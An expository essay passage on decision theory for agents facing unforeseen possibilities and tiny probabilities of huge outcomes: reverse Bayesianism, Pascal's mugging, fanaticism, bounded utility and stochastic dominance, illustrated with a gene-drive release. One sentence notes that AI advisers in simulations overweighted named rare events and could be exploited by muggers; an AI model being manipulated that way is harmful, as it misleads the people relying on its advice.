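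Even the ratios between the existing probabilities may have to change when you consider a new possibility. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson imagine that you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and are not just good friends. Then someone suggests a new explanation, that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. This makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, because good friends might well plan a party together.

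Anna Mahtani's example is simpler. You are staying in a flat where Bob, a tenant, lives with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give each of them a probability of 1/2. You then realise that there may be another tenant, and you give that person 1/5. If you keep Bob and the landlord equal, each gets 2/5, but "a tenant is singing" is now more likely than "the landlord is singing", although they were equally likely before. If you instead keep those two statements equally likely, the landlord gets 1/2 and Bob only 3/10. No probabilities can preserve both ratios unless the other tenant gets zero.

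Defenders can answer Steele and Stefánsson by dividing the change into two steps. *Unforeseen Evidence* describes a rule under which the agent first enlarges its list, keeping the old ratios, and then updates in the ordinary way on anything it has learned. The ratio between affair and friendship could change in the second step. This doesn't help with Mahtani's flat, where you have learned only that another tenant is possible and still need to decide which of your old descriptions to treat as basic.

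Wenmackers and Romeijn use a similar rule for scientific hypotheses. According to *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021), their version loses the guarantee that a Bayesian learner will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, but a modified rule keeps a form of that guarantee.

A further difficulty is that other agents may choose what this one becomes aware of. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, Alice is driving towards an opponent who can predict her perfectly. A crash is worth −10 to her, and swerving while the opponent drives straight is worth −1. If she is committed to driving straight, a normal opponent will foresee this and swerve. But suppose that when an opponent drives straight at her, she realises that some opponents might never swerve. If she thinks the probability that this opponent is one of them is above 1/10, she will swerve. A normal opponent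 who foresees this can drive straight at her so that she thinks of the possibility and swerves.

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) describes the same problem in contracts. There, a party that becomes aware of new possibilities applies reverse Bayesianism only to those that the other party's behaviour hasn't ruled out.

### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

West avoids estimating the catch-all and instead applies Cantelli's inequality to the agent's future changes of mind. Let *d* be the agent's current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and let *R* be the expected total of the squares of all the changes that further thought would make to *d*. Then the probability that unlimited thought would reverse the ranking satisfies

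P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + *d*² / *R*)

With *d* at 3 and *R* at 1, the limit is 0.10.

The formula requires that the agent can't predict the direction of its future changes of mind. West defends this by arguing that someone who can foresee that more thought will lower an estimate should lower it now. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knew about the delay could make money from it.

West would estimate *R* from the changes the agent has already made. Suppose its last three changes were 4, 2 and 1, and each future change will be half the size of the one before. Then *R* is 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1/3, and with *d* still at 3, the probability of a flip is at most 1/28. If an unexpectedly large change broke the pattern and led the agent to raise *R* to 9, the limit would rise to 1/2, so thinking for longer can leave an agent less sure.

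In West's chess comparison, Stockfish changed its preferred move on the 16th round of its search and changed back on the 18th. It stopped after the 20th, when the same move had led for three rounds. Afonso objects that chess programs have learned from familiar games. West answers that the formula holds for any pattern of changes, and that only the estimate of *R* depends on experience. But West thereby concedes most of Afonso's point, because an agent releasing its first gene drive has no such experience from which to estimate *R*.

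*R* also covers only what the agent would find by thinking about facts it already has. West says the most compelling reversals seem to come from facts people didn't know and couldn't have found by thinking. West expects people to consider the most important points first, but they can only go by what seems important to them at the time. Someone choosing between two research projects will leave until last the question of which one a friend called Bob finds cooler, but that may turn out to be the most important question if Bob becomes an influential politician.

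### Harms nobody has imagined

Insurers in the United States already have to estimate their losses from disasters that have never happened. A federal terrorism insurance programme required them to do this for a car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium-137. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose doing something similar for advanced AI. They think the main obstacle to estimating AI risk is that nobody can list everything that could go wrong.

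One approach to estimating catastrophe risk sorts catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined, and those known to God alone. In each round, one group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. If the underwriters expect an event once in a thousand years and put the loss at $50 billion, the event adds $50 million a year to the estimated risk. An analyst who counted only disasters that had already happened would leave out most of this risk.

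Carpenter and colleagues keep the groups separate because a vivid story can make an event seem likelier than it is. The underwriters can still give a terrifying scenario a probability close to zero. The paper proposes this arrangement and models it mathematically, but doesn't test how accurate underwriters would be. The model allows for mistakes about the size of a loss but assumes that they average out to zero, which is optimistic when underwriters have never had a real event to check their estimates against.

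This method addresses the value of the omitted outcomes more than the others do, because the underwriters have to estimate a loss as well as a probability. They take outcomes out of the catch-all one at a time, so their estimate leaves out whatever nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate what remains, whereas someone who had never tried might assume it was very large.

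One could apply the Good–Turing method to the scenarios themselves. If independent teams had written 200 of them, and 12 kinds of disaster appeared only once, the next scenario would have about a 6 per cent chance of describing a new kind. This figure might help the organisers decide when to stop collecting scenarios. But it would measure how close the teams were to running out of ideas, and the world can produce disasters that none of them would ever have thought of.

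### A probability without a value

Even if one of these methods established that the catch-all's probability was exactly 0.01, the agent would still need *v*, because releasing the gene drive would be worth 7.2 + 0.01*v*, as before. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events*, recognised that expected utility requires a value for unforeseen events as well as a probability, and suggested giving similar values to similar events. If whatever the agent has overlooked resembles the damage it foresaw, *v* is about −20 and release is worth 7.0. The suggestion is reasonable for a cyclist wondering about unusual road incidents, but less so for an agent that worries about the catch-all because it might contain something unlike anything on the list.

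The agent could instead use the average value of past surprises. Suppose it has a record of 12, eleven worth −5 and one worth −1,000. The average is about −88, so release is worth about 6.3. If the worst one had been worth −10,000, the average would be about −838, release would be worth about −1.2, and the agent should wait. The choice would then depend on a single entry, even before any dispute about how much weight extreme values deserve. The record also can't include a surprise that left nobody alive to record it.

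## How much very improbable, very large outcomes should count

A one in a trillion chance of gaining 10^15 has an expected value of 10^−12 × 10^15 = 1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility should therefore prefer it to a certain gain of 999, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. Tiny chances of huge losses can also determine the agent's choice. Suppose that, leaving the catch-all aside, releasing the gene drive is worth 7.2, and somebody then suggests that there is a one in a trillion chance it will set off a wave of extinctions worth −10^15. Release is now worth about −993, so the agent should wait. If the real probability is 200 times smaller, release is worth 2.2 and the agent should go ahead. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish those two probabilities.

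### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises this problem for agents that use something like the universal prior. The prior gives longer programs less weight, but even a short program can describe an enormous number. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of exponents more than 7 trillion 3s high. If the extra arrow adds 10 bits to a program, a hypothesis with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake starts out 1,024 times less probable than one with 3↑↑3 lives at stake, but the number of lives increases by a vastly larger factor.

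In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to reward him by magic the next day. Pascal values the money at one happy day and thinks the chance that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days, so the promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal gives him the wallet.

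More scepticism won't necessarily protect Pascal, because the mugger can raise the offer. Pascal is safe only if the probability he assigns to the promise being kept falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. That is a demanding condition. Promises of 10^20 days and 10^30 days both require magic, and the larger one isn't obviously ten billion times less credible. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. This is sensible, but Pascal could also have mistakenly valued the offer too low. Muggers could easily exploit an AI adviser that overestimated rare events whenever a question named them, as models did in the simulated cities.

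### Expected utilities that don't exist

An agent that considers every computable hypothesis has to weigh infinitely many improbable, very large outcomes, rather than just one as Pascal does. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that such an agent may have no expected utilities to compare if its utility function is computable and has no upper limit.

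The proof uses a function, *B*, that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose the agent is considering an action it has never tried. Number all the programs, and let *B*(*n*) be the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for that action. For each program that sets a new record, the agent has a hypothesis that fits everything it has observed so far and predicts an outcome with a utility at least as large in absolute value as the record. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink, but no faster than some computable function. So infinitely often, the product of utility and probability is at least 1 in absolute value, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size does not converge.

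The expected utility of every untried action is therefore undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extends this result to agents that choose whole policies. It suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest solution, since the sum then always converges. Other possibilities are to consider fewer hypotheses, to use a utility function that no program can compute, or to let utility depend on more than the agent's perceptions. AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and it discounts later ones.

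In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a "dismal theorem" that raises a similar problem in climate policy. It concerns a society with limited data on how badly climate change could reduce its consumption. The society is unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so the probabilities it assigns shrink slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Suppose utility is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a fraction of today's. Each time consumption halves, utility becomes twice as negative. If the probability of *n* halvings is proportional to 1/*n*⁴, the product of probability and loss is proportional to 0.1 for 10 halvings, 6.6 for 20 and about 1,300 for 30. The products keep growing, so the expected loss is infinite, and the society should give up almost anything today for a little more security.

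William Nordhaus replied that this follows only if extreme outcomes are probable enough and losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. He added that, by the same reasoning, a society should spend without limit to reduce any tiny chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid, and that no society does this. Limiting the worst case makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on the limit. In the example, stopping at 30 halvings (about a billionth of today's consumption) gives a total more than 150 times as large as stopping at 20 (about a millionth).

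### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a gamble with any chance of success, however small, is better than any certain gain, however large, if the gamble's finite prize is large enough. Wilkinson (2020) accepts this view for moral choices in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. In one of his examples, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria or pay for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks funding the research is better even if that chance is 1 in 10^100.

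He doesn't rely on expected utility to show this. His first argument is a series of trades:

1. Start with an act that is certain to save one life.
2. Compare it with an act that saves 10 billion lives with a probability of 0.999999, and otherwise none. The second act seems better.
3. Multiply the probability by 0.999999 again and increase the number of lives enormously. This seems better still.
4. Repeat the step until the probability is as low as you like. Getting below one in a trillion takes about 27.6 million steps.
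5. If each act is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. The agent should therefore give up a certain rescue for a chance of less than one in a trillion.

The argument assumes that a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability, and that "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Wilkinson admits that someone might reject the first assumption rather than accept fanaticism.

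Wilkinson puts more weight on an argument about the Indus Valley civilisation. Suppose an agent that cares about all the value in history denies that a particular long shot is better than a guaranteed gain. It is also unsure how good life was in the Indus Valley, which neither option can change. If that uncertainty is wide enough, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely to reach every possible total, and more likely to reach some. The agent then has to prefer the long shot. Yet it knows that if it studied the Indus Valley for years and removed the uncertainty, it would stop preferring the long shot, whatever it learned. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

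Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principle behind this argument conflicts with fanaticism too. The conflict arises with the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. If two such gambles were run separately, a fanatic would prefer the second to whatever the first turned out to pay. If foreseeing this were enough to make the second gamble better than the first now, the same reasoning would also make the first better than the second.

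### Ignoring small probabilities

The oldest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter in 1714. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of about 1 in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and people ignore that risk. Under this rule, Pascal would refuse to give the mugger his wallet, because the chance that the mugger will deliver the huge reward he promises is below the threshold.

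The philosopher Nick Smith defends ignoring very small probabilities on the ground that no real agent can calculate with unlimited precision. If a rule lets the agent ignore outcomes with a probability of 0, it must also allow a small margin of error above 0. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need its own margin of error, which would let the agent ignore slightly larger probabilities, and so on up to 1. Bradley Monton argues instead that we live only once. A gamble that succeeds once in a trillion attempts may be a good policy in the long run, but nobody lives long enough to benefit. Wilkinson thinks this argument works better for choices about a person's own life than for moral choices, because many people make such moral choices and some of their gambles may eventually succeed.

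Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that the effect of any fixed threshold also depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent with the gene drive ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.01. It counts the foreseen damage, which has a probability of 0.09. But if it studies that damage more carefully and divides it into ten kinds, each with a probability of 0.009, it ignores them all, so the closer study makes it less cautious.

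Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, repair the rule by applying the threshold to the extremes of the whole distribution. The agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and, except to break ties, ignores those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold. Dividing the damage into ten kinds now makes no difference. But Beckstead and Thomas, who don't endorse this rule, show that it has the strange result that creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, however close the two probabilities are. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to cyclical preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

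### Limiting how much anything can be worth

An agent can instead count every outcome, however improbable, but limit how much any outcome can be worth. If Pascal thinks no amount of happy life is worth more than a million happy days, the mugger's promise is worth at most 10^6 × 10^−16 = 10^−10 happy days.

Limiting how much value an outcome can have has odd effects even on choices that involve no tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If the value of 10^10 happy years is close enough to the limit, the extra years are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, so the first bet is better.

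If the limit applies to the value of the whole world, distant events can change what an agent should do here. If there is enough flourishing life in other galaxies, the total is already close to the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing. The limit may even lead an agent to bet on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the theory is false, the world is already so good that modest benefits for everyone alive hardly matter. An agent might therefore give up those benefits to help only a few people, and only if the theory is true.

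Limits on losses are harder to defend than limits on gains, because each further year of suffering seems as bad as the one before. But an agent worried about catastrophe needs a limit on losses for its expected utilities to exist.

### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, starts from the almost universally accepted rule that a rational agent never chooses a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Tarsney proposes making this the only rule, so that an agent may choose any option that no other option dominates.

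At first this looks far too permissive. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

The answer changes if the agent cares about the total value of the world and is unsure how much value the rest of it contains. For any total *x*, the gamble lets the agent reach *x* if it succeeds and the value of the rest of the world is up to 2 below *x*, but prevents this if it fails and that value is less than 1 above *x*. When the agent's uncertainty is spread widely, the value is almost twice as likely to be in the first range as in the second. The gamble therefore makes the agent more likely to reach any given total, so it dominates.

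Tarsney calculates how closely stochastic dominance matches expected value for an agent that is 95 per cent sure the rest of the world is worth between −500 and +500 lives. Suppose a gamble has a 0.5 probability of losing one life and a probability *p* of saving two. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.25, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing when *p* is above about 0.2523. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, these thresholds become 0.00025 and about 0.0030, so the agent has much more freedom to refuse it.

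When an agent chooses between a certain gain and a long shot, there is a probability below which no prize is large enough to make the long shot dominate. This threshold is roughly the certain gain divided by the width of the middle half of the agent's probability distribution for the value of the rest of the world. If the certain gain is 10 lives and the width is a billion lives, the threshold is 10^−8, so the agent may accept or refuse any long shot less likely than that.

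This is probably the most appealing way to justify Pascal's refusal to hand over his wallet, because it needs no arbitrary threshold and no limit on value. But it makes the agent's obligations depend on how uncertain it is about distant places. If the width were 10^13 lives, a large enough prize with a probability only slightly above one in a trillion could require the agent to give up saving ten people. Wilkinson uses the same mathematics in the Indus Valley argument, but treats this sort of dependence as a reason to accept fanaticism.

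### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of ranking gambles with very improbable, very large rewards has a serious drawback. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10^21.

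A theory that ranks each ticket above the one before it must either prefer the final ticket to the original or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it prefers the final ticket. A theory that rejects one of the exchanges, which they call timid, must say that sometimes no increase in the reward can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

They show that timidity goes further than ordinary caution. Suppose a golden ticket in a raffle would save 1,000 lives, and the chance of drawing it is 0.1. Under a timid theory, saving any number of lives with a probability of 0.099 might be no better. Now suppose the ticket instead saves 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of the cases where it is drawn, and 999 in the other 1 per cent. This seems a clear improvement, since a drawn ticket almost always saves ten times as many people and otherwise saves only one fewer. Each further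 change multiplies the larger number by ten and takes one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the prize saves 10^1,003 lives with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise none. The timid theory therefore implies that at least one of these changes was not an improvement.

Besides betting on long shots, a reckless agent ranks the St Petersburg gamble above every prize the gamble could yield, so whatever it won, it would give something up to exchange its winnings for another try. It also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any guaranteed finite reward, because it would already give up the guaranteed reward for the same chance of a large enough finite one.

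In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that a general ban on fanatical preferences conflicts with three plausible principles, including that preferences must not be circular and that no outcome is the best or worst possible. Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism accept incomplete preferences, which don't always rank a long shot above or below a sure gain. This avoids both fanaticism and a general ban on it, but may give no guidance to an agent that has to choose.

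### Outcomes that nobody has described

The mugger's reward and the wave of extinctions are both improbable, but somebody has described them, so the agent knows roughly how good or bad each would be and which act might cause it. It can also look for evidence, for instance by checking whether other species depend on the mosquito. It doesn't know how good or bad the outcomes in the catch-all would be, or whether releasing the drive or waiting might cause them. The catch-all's probability also isn't tiny, since 0.01 is ten billion times as large as one in a trillion.

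A mugger can't persuade someone to hand over a wallet by appealing to outcomes he hasn't described, because for every unimagined reward for handing it over, there may be another for keeping it. One could say the same to Bostrom's mugger, but his promise is at least slight evidence that the reward would come from handing over the wallet rather than keeping it.

The agent can also ignore any outcome in the catch-all that would happen whatever it did. An unforeseen asteroid would reduce the value of releasing the drive and of waiting by the same amount, so it wouldn't affect *v*, the difference between the two. The agent can ignore the rest only if the possible gains and losses from release cancel out, which DiGiovanni and others dispute. Even perfect symmetry between gains and losses may not be enough if the values are extreme.

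Suppose that if something unlisted happens, release turns out better than waiting by 4 with probability 1/4, by 16 with probability 1/8, by 64 with probability 1/16 and so on, and that losses of the same sizes are equally likely. The gains contribute 1, 2, 4 and so on to *v*, and the losses −1, −2, −4 and so on. An agent that adds the first ten gains and the first ten losses gets 0. If it also adds the eleventh loss, it gets −1,024, which makes release worth about −3.0. If it adds the eleventh gain instead, release is worth about 17.4. Adding more terms would not settle the matter, because *v* has no expected value. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence about humanity's future supports a probability distribution with this kind of problem.

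### What each position does with *v*

Fanaticism is of little help here because it concerns choices between a certain gain and a long shot whose prize and probability the agent knows. The agent knows neither for the outcomes in the catch-all. If the agent has a distribution for *v* with a definite average, it can use that average even if nearly all of it comes from one extreme possibility. If the average doesn't exist, as in the last example, expected utility can't rank release against waiting.

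Ignoring small probabilities removes the whole catch-all only if the threshold is above 0.01, a hundred times Buffon's figure, but a lower threshold can remove its most extreme part. In the record of 12 past surprises whose average made release worth about −1.2, the worst surprise, at −10,000, accounts for a twelfth of the catch-all, a probability of about 0.0008. With a threshold of 0.001, the agent ignores that surprise, values release at about 7.2 and goes ahead. With a threshold of 0.0005, it still counts about 40 per cent of that probability, and release is worth about 3.8. With a threshold of 0.0001, release is worth about −0.2 and the agent waits. The choice therefore depends on a threshold for which the agent has no evidence.

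*Expected Value Fanaticism*, an overview of the debate, also discusses ignoring outcomes because the agent knows they won't happen, rather than because their probability falls below a threshold. An agent might know that the mugger has no magic powers, but it can't know in the same way that nothing in the catch-all will happen.

A limit on value is more useful, because the agent can apply it without describing the outcome. If release can be at most 500 worse than waiting, the agent should go ahead whatever the catch-all contains, but a limit of −1,000 does not settle the choice. The limit may be much lower, for instance −10^9 for the loss of everything the agent cares about. A probability of about 7 in a billion that release would cause that loss would then cancel its other benefits.

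Stochastic dominance gives different results for described and undescribed outcomes. If *v* is −500, release has an expected value of 2.2, but it doesn't dominate waiting by itself, because it might do damage. It does dominate for an agent that cares about the total value of the world, and whose uncertainty has the same shape as in Tarsney's example, once the 95 per cent range is wider than about −2,240 to +2,240. If *v* is −700, the range has to be wider than about −38,000 to +38,000. For the described wave of extinctions, under Tarsney's approximation, the agent can go ahead unless the middle half of its distribution is more than about 7 trillion wide. An agent that knows only that the catch-all has a probability of 0.01 can't run this test, because it also needs a distribution for *v*.
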